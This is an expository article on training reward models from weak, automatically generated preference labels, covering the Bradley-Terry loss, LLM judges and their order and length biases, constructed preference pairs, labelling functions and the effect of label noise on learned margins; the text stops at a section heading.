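# Training reward models on weak, automatically generated preference labels

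## Reward models, preference labels and three kinds of weak label

A reward model, usually a neural network, gives an AI system's output a score meant to measure how good the output is. Developers use these scores to train another model, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human preferences. Developers need a proxy because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Most people can, however, look at two answers and say which is better. A preference label is a record of one such judgement.

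In early systems, people supplied the labels. Many now come from programs, other AI models and logs of user behaviour, at a small fraction of the price. These labels are often weak, meaning that they are wrong, one-sided, or attached to a whole conversation when the developer wants a score for each reply. In practice, developers need to know how much of a good reward they can still recover from such labels, and how to do it.

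### From comparisons to a trained policy

The idea of learning a reward from human judgements is fairly old, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled it up to deep neural networks. They trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true score. Software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour, and a person picked the better clip in each pair. They then fitted a reward network to all the choices so far, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise the predicted reward. These processes ran in parallel, so that new behaviour kept producing new comparisons.

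The people in these experiments took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward covered the rest. A reward model is economical because reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, which would be too expensive for people to grade in full.

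For language models, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against that reward model.

Suppose a rail company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. A customer asks how to get a refund for a cancelled train, and the developer draws two answers from the current assistant. Answer A gives the correct procedure in two sentences. Answer B is three times as long, with headings and a friendly opening, and it states the wrong deadline. A labeller marks A as better. After training on many thousands of such pairs, the reward model can score answers that no labeller has seen. The assistant then writes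 new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

In that last step the developer does not maximise the reward alone. The usual objective is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where x is the question, y the answer, and KL a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the assistant as it was before this stage. The constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reason for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

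### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to numbers, a developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

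The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores answer A to the refund question at 3.1 and answer B at 0.9. The margin is 2.2, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)), or about 0.90. The labeller did prefer A, so the loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.105. If the scores had been equal, the probability would have been 0.5 and the loss about 0.693.

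Training changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss. For a pair with margin m, the slope has magnitude 1 − σ(m), and training widens the margin. At a margin of 2.2 the magnitude is only 0.10, so the pair has little further effect. If the labeller had marked B by mistake, the loss would have been 2.305 and the magnitude 0.90, so the pair would have moved the scores nine times as strongly and in the wrong direction.

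The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction. A score of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for answers to different questions need not share a scale. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same best policy under the objective above if they differ only by an amount that depends on the question.

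In practice, the reward model is a language model with one small added layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Lambert notes that developers commonly train it for just one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. He calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation of human preferences. In early work, Christiano and colleagues modified it by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people still make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

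### Pairwise and pointwise labels

The labels so far are pairwise. A pointwise label applies to a single output. Examples are a thumbs-up, a mark from 1 to 5, and the result of a program's check that an answer is correct. With good-or-bad labels, the developer can train the reward model as an ordinary classifier. If σ(r) is the predicted probability that the answer is good, the loss is −log σ(r) for an answer marked good and −log(1 − σ(r)) for one marked bad. Here the score r does have a natural zero, the point at which good and bad are predicted to be equally likely.

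A pairwise label doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. A pointwise label does rate absolute quality, but the labeller has to apply the same standard to every answer. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than scores in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

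Developers often convert ratings into preference labels. A common method takes several rated answers to the same question, picks the highest-rated as the chosen answer, and draws the rejected one at random from the rest. This discards the size of the gap between ratings, so a 5 against a 4 gets the same binary label as a 5 against a 1. Developers often discard the strength of preference from finer comparisons too. In early RLHF work at the AI company Anthropic, labellers placed each pair on an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but the researchers kept only the direction.

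The rail assistant's logs yield pointwise labels because a customer normally sees only one answer. To get pairs, the developer must generate a second answer to the same question and have a person or a program compare the two.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning step. It defines the reward of an answer y as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to y. It uses this reward in the same −log σ loss, so lowering the loss raises the policy's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

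Several methods for handling bad labels have versions written for DPO. DPO's loss has the same form as an ordinary reward model's, so a correction that acts only on the label or the margin also applies to the reward model.

### Why developers automate the labels

The most obvious reason is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) reports about 169,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogue comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. At Lambert's prices, that many labels would cost about $169,000 or more from people and less than $1,700 from a model.

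Human labelling is also a recurring expense. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, though he adds that there is little public documentation of this. A developer who trains in several rounds therefore wants fresh labels for each round, and human labelling is slow to arrange. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a larger share of the early batches discarded than of the later ones.

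People also judge some tasks poorly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two measurements of agreement on preference labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and labellers at OpenAI agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. Some of the disagreement is probably over pairs of replies that are about equally good. In one pair shown in the paper, a user wants help with a running routine and both replies only ask what kind. Both figures come from general assistant tasks, so they don't show how well people judge long proofs or unfamiliar code. For some hard tasks, though, a program can check what a tired reader would miss, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

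The agreement figures also show that human labels are noisy, so the developer is choosing between labels with different faults and different prices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated preferences have low noise and high bias. Bias is arguably worse for a reward model, because collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias.

### Three ways in which a label can be weak

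Machine learning had terms for poor labels before RLHF became common. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides weak supervision into inaccurate, incomplete and inexact supervision. The distinction is useful because each fault needs a different remedy. Simply adding weakly labelled data may not help, and *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* warns that it can sometimes make a model worse.

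**Inaccurate** labels may be wrong. An AI judge that compares the two refund answers might pick B for its length and polish. Crude rules err far more often. When Hauptvogel and colleagues tried the rule "prefer the longer answer" on a tenth of HH-RLHF, it matched the recorded human choice in 52.36% of the pairs it decided. Methods for handling wrong labels are called label-noise learning. Some change the loss so that a given rate of wrong labels does less damage, and others find suspect examples and remove or relabel them. Zhou observes that most of the theory assumes random errors. But a judge that favors long answers makes systematic errors, and a reward model can learn to score length as if it were quality.

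**Incomplete** labels cover only part of the data. Zhou describes two general remedies: active learning, which asks an expert to label the most informative unlabelled examples, and semi-supervised learning, which uses the structure of the unlabelled data, for instance by assuming that examples in the same cluster share a label. Labels from user logs are often incomplete in a one-sided way. Some customers press thumbs-up after a good answer from the rail assistant, but most press nothing, whether the answer was good or bad. The developer then has known positives and an unlabelled mixture, but no known negatives. Treating every unrated answer as bad would mislabel most of the good ones.

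Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning addresses this case. *Micro Text Classification Based on Balanced Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method assumes the labelled positives resemble the positives hidden in the unlabelled data. The developer can then estimate how much the hidden positives contribute to the loss on the unlabelled data and subtract it, which leaves an estimate of the negatives' contribution. The calculation requires the share of positives in the unlabelled data, and it becomes inaccurate if customers press the button only for certain kinds of good answer.

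**Inexact** labels apply to a whole when the developer wants a reward for each of its parts. For example, a customer might give one star to a conversation in which the rail assistant sent six replies, even though five of them may have been fine. Multi-instance learning is the family of methods for such labels. It calls the whole a bag and the parts instances. In its standard form, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, but which one is unknown. Zhou's example is drug discovery, where chemists know that a molecule works but not which of its many shapes is responsible. In the one-star conversation, bad replies would be the "positive" class, since a single bad reply can spoil the whole conversation.

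Other versions of multi-instance learning assume that every part contributes to the label. Christiano and colleagues in effect made this assumption, without using the name. Their labels compared whole clips but their reward scored single moments, so they assumed that the value of a clip is the sum of the rewards within it. A cruder approach gives each part the label of the whole. Outcome reward models, which predict whether a worked solution will end in the right answer, do this for every token (word or word fragment) of the solution. Lambert notes that such training does not capture errors in the reasoning.

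Zhou remarks that the three faults often occur together in practice, and sometimes one can be converted into another. Jia and colleagues worked on customer-service conversations for which they could afford only one label per conversation. Every passage in an acceptable conversation is acceptable, but an unacceptable conversation may contain a single rude or evasive line among many harmless ones. They therefore treated all passages from acceptable conversations as known positives and all passages from unacceptable conversations as unlabelled, which turned an inexact-label problem into a PU problem.

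## How preference labels are generated automatically

The source of the labels mostly determines which of these faults a developer has to deal with. A program or a model can compare two finished outputs, or the developer can skip the comparison by producing the outputs in a way that makes one very probably better.

### Language models as judges

The use of AI labels for this purpose goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a method from Anthropic for training a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. The assistant wrote two responses to a prompt. A second language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. As the label, they used the probabilities that the feedback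 model assigned to (A) and (B), scaled to sum to one. They combined the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness in one training set.

A soft label splits the preference between the two responses, for example 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With m as the margin, the loss for the pair is −0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m), which is smallest where σ(m) = 0.6, at a margin of about 0.41. With a hard label of 1 and 0, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that choices given 70% turn out right about 70% of the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it usually settled on one response in the process, and its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1. Clamping them to between 40% and 60%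 improved the results. Under that limit the target margin cannot exceed 0.41, so the label indicates little more than which response is preferred.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used AI labels alone and compared them with human ones. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Google's PaLM 2 models labelled pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue replies that people had already labelled. With the best prompt for each task, the largest model matched the human choice in 78.0% of the summary pairs, 69.1% of the pairs judged for helpfulness and 72.1% of those judged for harmlessness. The summary figure is slightly above the 73–77% rate at which human labellers agreed with one another, but Lee and colleagues measured the model's agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier.

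The policy trained on AI labels performed about as well as the one trained on human labels. Human evaluators preferred its summaries in 50% of comparisons and its helpful replies in 52%. They rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% of the other policy's.

The order in which a judge reads two responses affects its verdict. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 models compare each pair of summaries twice, with the order reversed the second time. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18% of the pairs, the middle one in 21% and the smallest in 56%. The largest model's bias nearly always favoured the first response, while the other two models favoured the second. To reduce this bias, Lee and colleagues averaged the two runs. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, each response averages 0.5, and that label trains the reward model to score the two about equally.

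Judges have improved since then, though unevenly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with expert human labels, the judges matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of the pairs on which the human had a preference. GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 83.2%, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, reached 83.6%. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct labels, the same two models scored 66.7% and 81.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%. Newer judges are much better at finding the correct response, but their agreement with human preferences has barely changed, probably because people's disagreement with one another limits how high it can go.

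Norman and colleagues argue that match rates flatter the judges. They prefer Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, κ lies between 0.38 and 0.51, and the gap between κ and the match rate has been attributed to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because if a judge matched people 85% of the time and chance alone gave one in three, κ would be about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which the match rate leaves out and κ apparently includes. Ties matter to a developer who forces the judge to choose, because the label is largely arbitrary when people consider the two responses equal.

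Judges' verdicts also still depend on the order in which the two responses appear. For the median judge, reversing the order changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, it changed the verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs. Repeating the query in the same order does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, yet it had the strongest position bias of the 21 models, choosing one position about 69% of the time.

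### From a judge's scores to training pairs

In many recent open datasets, the judge scores each response separately and the developer builds the pairs afterwards. UltraFeedback, a widely used set from 2023, contains GPT-4's ratings of four responses per prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, GPT-4o scored responses from many models, and the developers took the highest-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research writing, reports 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and 270,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture, compared with 7,000 in HelpSteer2 and 22,000 in HelpSteer3, two open sets with human preferences.

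The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of the method. The developers sampled several responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, with a separate prompt for safety. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with ties broken at random. The developers then discarded every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep length from being mistaken for quality. They used the pairs for DPO, but the pairs could also train a reward model.

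Scoring one response at a time removes the order effect, but it allows the judge's standard to change with the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which the answers stayed fixed and only the worked examples in the judge's prompt changed. When most of the examples were labeled "yes", the judge's acceptance rate rose 29.5 points above the human consensus on one benchmark and 19.5 points on another. Examples that were mostly "no" had no comparable effect, though the experiment included only one such set per benchmark. A shift that raises every score equally would cancel when the developer pairs responses to the same question, but it would remain in pointwise labels.

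Judges can also have biases that a high match rate hides. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judges and finds a bias towards longer responses in all but Skywork. Norman and colleagues, however, report almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. This is puzzling because people preferred the longer response in about 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons that Hauptvogel and colleagues examined, and a judge that usually agrees with people should show some of the same tendency. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt template.

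*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) expresses Lambert's contrast between noisy human labels and biased AI labels as a formula in which an AI judge's score is the true reward plus a bias δ(x), a fixed function of what it judges. The contrast is too sharp, since people also favour longer responses. The AI judge's bias may also vary by subject. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that basic AI labelling agreed closely with people on some categories of prompt but fell notably short on others.

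### Pairs ordered by construction

A developer can label a pair of outputs without a judge by deliberately making one of them worse. Brown, Goo and Niekum did this for game-playing and simulated robots in 2019, with a method called D-REX. They trained a policy to imitate a set of demonstrations, then ran it with increasing numbers of random actions. They assumed that noisier runs were worse and fitted a reward function to the resulting pairs. The labels are wrong wherever noise does no harm, for instance when the policy was already failing or when a random action is a good one.

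For language models, the prompt can be used instead of noise to make one response worse than another. In RLCD, which Yang, Klein and colleagues published in 2023, the same model answers a question twice, once under a prompt that encourages the wanted quality (say, harmlessness) and once under a prompt that encourages its opposite. The response to the encouraging prompt is always labeled as the preferred one. Contrasting prompts make the two responses differ more, whereas responses to an identical prompt are often so alike that a judge's choice between them is mostly random. The label is still wrong when the discouraging prompt doesn't make the response worse.

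Preference labels can also be based on model size. Hauptvogel and colleagues describe a method by Kim and colleagues (2023) that ranked responses by assuming that larger models, and models given more examples in the prompt, do better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, simplified this by using a model with 3 billion parameters to write every chosen response and one with 1.5 billion from the same family to write every rejected one. GPT-4o's judgments matched the labels in 80.5% of the pairs, so by that standard about one label in five was reversed.

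Even so, when Geng and colleagues used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with DPO, its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs instead raised the average to 63.0, and the GPT-4o scoring alone for those pairs cost about $10,000. Training on the small models' pairs with labels from GPT-4o gave 62.9. These results are for a policy trained directly on the pairs, and a separate reward model might respond differently.

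To explain how two weak models (the teachers) can improve a stronger one (the student), Geng and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which every model is a linear classifier and its accuracy depends on the angle between its weight vector and the true one. The cosine of this angle is α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one. Training towards the better teacher's answers and away from the worse one's moves the student along the difference between the teachers' weight vectors, after both are scaled to the same length. This difference has a component of size α_c − α_r in the true direction, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest is error, but in high dimensions it is nearly at right angles to the student's own errors for most pairs of teachers, so it does little damage at first. The proof requires the better teacher to be right more often on average, but not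 on every pair.

In the same paper, training on constructed pairs that ranked a 72-billion-parameter model's responses above those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse than it was before. Across 21 combinations of models, the benefit grew with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response before training to 81.1 afterwards. The rule "prefer the larger model" does not distinguish differences in correctness from differences in formatting, so training can amplify any consistent difference between the two models' responses.

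In West-of-N, a method that Pace, Mallinson and colleagues published in 2024, the developer trains a first reward model on existing preference labels, samples N responses to each new question from one policy, and pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to train the next reward model. The LLM-jp recipe selects pairs the same way, using a judge's scores. Picking the extremes widens the real gap in quality, which makes a reversed label less likely, but it also selects for scoring errors. If quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, error makes up, on average, half of the score gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. If the error follows a feature such as length, the paired responses will differ more in length than randomly chosen ones would.

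### Labelling functions and label models

Well before language models could act as judges, developers labelled data with small programs called labelling functions. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) describes them as heuristics that vote on the true label and may disagree or abstain. For preference data, a labelling function takes two responses and returns A, B or nothing. A label model then combines the votes into a probability.

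Suppose the rail company writes three functions to compare its refund answers. One checks the stated deadline against the company's published policy and is right 80% of the time. Another picks the longer answer and is right 60% of the time, and the third picks the answer with more numbers in it and is right 65% of the time. On the pair from the previous section, the deadline check picks A, the short correct answer. The other two pick B, so a majority vote would choose the wrong answer.

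A label model weights each vote by log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the function's accuracy. The weights are 1.39 for the deadline check, 0.41 for length and 0.62 for numbers. A therefore leads by 1.39 − 0.41 − 0.62 = 0.36, and the probability that A is better is σ(0.36), or about 0.59. This assumes that the functions make their mistakes independently. But long answers tend to contain more numbers, so the two votes for B partly repeat the same evidence. If the number count depended only on length, its weight should be zero, and the probability that A is better would be 0.73.

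The developer usually has to estimate each function's accuracy from the votes themselves, because the method is meant to work without true labels. A vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and e = 2a − 1 measures how far a function with accuracy a is above chance. If errors are independent, the average product of two functions' votes equals the product of their e values. In the example, those averages would be 0.12 for deadline and length, 0.18 for deadline and numbers, and 0.06 for length and numbers. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e² for the deadline check, which is 0.12 × 0.18 / 0.06 = 0.36, so e = 0.6 and a = 0.8. This calculation requires that the functions do better than chance and do not duplicate one another's votes.

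Hauptvogel and colleagues used Snorkel, an established system for label models, to apply the approach to four preference datasets. HH-RLHF and a set of about 3,300 MT-Bench comparisons have human labels. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback with labels based on GPT-4's ratings, one using its overall score and the other using the mean of its separate ratings, so accuracy on them means agreement with GPT-4.

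Their functions favoured responses that were longer, were harder to read by the Flesch formula, had a less varied vocabulary, contained more numbers and were more positive in tone. Another function counted phrases that GPT-4 had suggested as typical of good or bad responses. The researchers kept only the phrases that were at least 10% more frequent in either the chosen or the rejected responses. For HH-RLHF they added lists of offensive, harmful and vulgar words. In the UltraFeedback sets, the chosen responses contained more of the harmful words than the rejected ones, and the researchers decided not to base a rule on this.

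On HH-RLHF, the most accurate function, the list of offensive words, reached 60% accuracy but labeled only 1.3% of the pairs. The functions were more accurate on the mean-rating version of UltraFeedback (56% to 72%) and on MT-Bench (59% to 70%). On pairs not used for fitting, the label model matched 53.0% of the original labels in HH-RLHF, 56.6% in UltraFeedback by overall score and 64.5% in UltraFeedback by mean rating. For MT-Bench, only the accuracy on the fitting set is known, which is 67.8%.

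Combining the functions gained little. On the fitting sets for MT-Bench and mean-rated UltraFeedback, the length rule alone, with a coin flip wherever it abstained, would have scored about 69.0% and 66.6%, slightly above the label model's 67.8% and 66.0%. This is probably because the functions overlap, since a longer text usually contains more numbers and repeats more of its words.

To measure the benefit, Hauptvogel and colleagues trained reward models on a small set of original labels, then added weakly labelled pairs, starting with those the label model was most confident about. For three datasets, the weak pairs came from the remaining data, with the original labels removed. For MT-Bench, they generated about 24,200 new pairs with two 7-billion-parameter models. The scores below are F1 on held-out original labels. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it behaves much like accuracy.

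| Dataset | Original labels | F1 without weak labels | Best F1 with weak labels | Weak pairs in that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 | 956 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 | 988 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 | 2,432 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 2,419 | 61.43 | 63.42 | 1,890 |
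| UltraFeedback, overall score | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 | 2,106 |
| UltraFeedback, mean rating | 5,726 | 71.60 | 73.51 | 692 |
| UltraFeedback, mean rating | 2,863 | 69.00 | 70.99 | 323 |
| UltraFeedback, mean rating | 1,146 | 65.11 | 68.28 | 453 |
| MT-Bench | 898 | 71.23 | 78.24 | 16,622 |

Weak labels helped most where there were few original labels, and on HH-RLHF they hurt performance once there were several thousand original labels. Adding all the weak pairs regardless of confidence lowered the score in nine of the eleven settings, in the worst case from 59.50 to 52.09. The smaller gains in the table are somewhat doubtful because each is the best of up to 14 runs, selected on the same data used to measure the gain. The MT-Bench gain is large, and every run there beat the baseline, but the evaluation set had only 386 pairs and the scores varied between 72 and 78 with no clear pattern. The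 researchers did not train a policy on any of these reward models.

Such rules can mislabel pairs. When a prompt asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the response "What year?" to "1867". A model judge would rarely make that mistake, and its labels are also cheap. Hand-written functions are therefore most useful when they draw on information the judge lacks, such as the company policy used in the deadline check.

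### Vision-language models and robot behaviour

In robotics, RL-VLM-F, published in 2024 by Yufei Wang, Zhanyi Sun and colleagues, replaces the human in the procedure of Christiano and colleagues with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The developer supplies one sentence describing the goal, such as folding a cloth. As the robot policy practises in simulation, software draws pairs of camera images from its attempts. The vision-language model describes and compares the two images, then picks the one closer to the goal or marks the pair as undecided. The method discards the undecided pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the rest.

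Each label compares two single images, although the policy produces whole trajectories, so the label misses anything that shows only in motion, such as speed or a rough grip, and anything the camera does not capture. Errors are most common when the two images show nearly equal progress, and such pairs become frequent as the policy starts to behave the same way each time. Later work such as PrefVLM keeps the vision-language model but sends uncertain pairs to people to label.

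### User behaviour and answer checks

Some labels come from events that would happen anyway. A customer who copies the rail assistant's answer probably found it useful, and the log records the copying without extra work, though this record is as one-sided as a thumbs-up. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run a set of tests. This check is usually reliable for the final answer, but it doesn't assess each step, so a solution with faulty reasoning passes if it reaches the right answer.

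| Source | Unit labelled | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge comparing two responses | Pair of responses | Verdict depends on order; fixed tastes such as length; arbitrary choices on ties |
| Model judge scoring one response | Single response | Standard shifts with the prompt; fixed tastes; tied scores |
| Stronger and weaker model or prompt | Pair of responses | Reversed when the weaker source does better; style differences count as quality |
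| Best and worst of N samples | Pair of responses | Selects the scorer's own largest mistakes |
| Demonstrations with injected noise | Pair of trajectories | Wrong where noise does no harm |
| Labelling functions with a label model | Pair of responses | Surface features only; overlapping votes counted twice |
| Vision-language model | Pair of camera images | Unreliable on similar images; misses motion and hidden objects |
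| User behaviour such as copying | Single response | One-sided; no action does not mean a bad response |
| Final-answer check | Whole solution | Passes faulty reasoning with a correct result |

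## How wrong labels change the learned reward

Nearly every automatic source of preference labels puts some pairs in the wrong order. The harm to the learned reward depends on how many pairs the source reverses and which ones, so analyses usually start from a model of how the errors are distributed across pairs.

### Three models of label noise

The noise rate ε is the probability that a recorded label is the opposite of the true one. Under **uniform noise**, ε is the same for every example. If a bug in the rail company's logging script swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random fifth of the pairs, ε is 0.2 whatever the answers contain. Uniform noise is easy to simulate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for instance, describes tests on pairs of handwritten digits, where the reward is the digit itself and the experimenters flip each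 label with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4.

Under **class-conditional noise**, ε depends only on the true label. For example, customers might press thumbs-down on 5% of the rail assistant's good answers and, out of politeness, thumbs-up on 30% of its bad ones. In pairwise data, the class is the position of the better answer, so a judge that favours the first answer produces this noise. Shuffling the order makes the noise uniform. If the judge errs on 5% of pairs when the better answer comes first and 25% when it comes second, shuffling gives every pair an error rate of 15%.

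Under **instance-dependent noise**, ε varies with the content. An AI judge that has never seen the company's refund policy might be wrong on 5% of pairs about opening hours and 40% of pairs about refund deadlines. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that noise in preference data is typically instance-dependent, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses a formal model in which the flip probability is one half on the boundary between the two classes and falls as an example lies deeper inside its own class. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a logistic model to predict the flip probability from features of the pair, such as length.

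A label can also favour the worse answer without having been flipped. If A has a 90% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry model, one labeller in ten would choose B on average. Such labels do not bias the fit, because the loss already allows for them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 labels drawn from this model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless label. The scaling trend seen with noiseless labels still held, though less tightly, and the paper's hypothesis is that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

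### What uniform flips do to the margin

Let m be the true margin between answers A and B. A record that A is better can arise in two ways: the labeller preferred A and the label survived, or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. Therefore

P(A recorded as better) = (1 − ε)σ(m) + ε(1 − σ(m)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m).

For the two refund answers, the true probability was 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the recorded probability is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.74. A reward model trained with the ordinary loss learns to predict the recorded labels, so its margin becomes log(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05 instead of 2.20. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation and then inverts it. One family of corrected losses is based on this inversion.

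The table gives the margin that the model would learn from unlimited data at several noise rates.

| True probability that A wins | True margin | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Flipping each label with probability ε multiplies small reward margins by roughly 1 − 2ε and shrinks large ones much more. No fitted margin can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. The reward model therefore loses most of the difference between an answer that wins 90% of the time and one that wins 99% of the time.

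In principle, wrong labels don't change the order of the answers as long as the error rate ε is below one half, because the recorded probability then exceeds one half exactly when the true probability does. If each question has two answers, a model trained on unlimited labels that can score every answer freely will give each margin the right sign.

When a question has more than two answers, the shrunken margins no longer add up, which can put the answers in the wrong order. Suppose four answers P, Q, R and S have true rewards of 6.0, 5.5, 2.5 and 0, and the labels compare only P with S, Q with R, and R with S. At ε = 0.2 the fitted margins are 1.38, 1.22 and 1.12. This places P 1.38 above S but Q 1.22 + 1.12 = 2.34 above S, so Q ranks above P even though P is better. Comparing every pair equally often restores the correct order.

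Smaller margins also weaken the policy's training. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and β = 1 in the objective from the first section, the best policy chooses A 90% of the time with the true margin of 2.20, but only 74% with the fitted margin of 1.05. Lowering β offsets the overall shrinkage, but not the extra compression of large margins. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, cite a result by Razin and colleagues that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce an optimisation landscape so flat that a policy is hard to train.

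For pointwise labels, class-conditional noise also shifts the zero point of the score. At the thumbs-up rates described above, an answer that is good with probability p receives a thumbs-up with probability 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.65p. Better answers still score higher, but the classifier predicts "good" whenever p is above 0.31 instead of 0.5. This is harmless if the developer only ranks answers, but serious if the developer uses the score to decide which answers are safe to send.

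### When the noise rate varies between pairs

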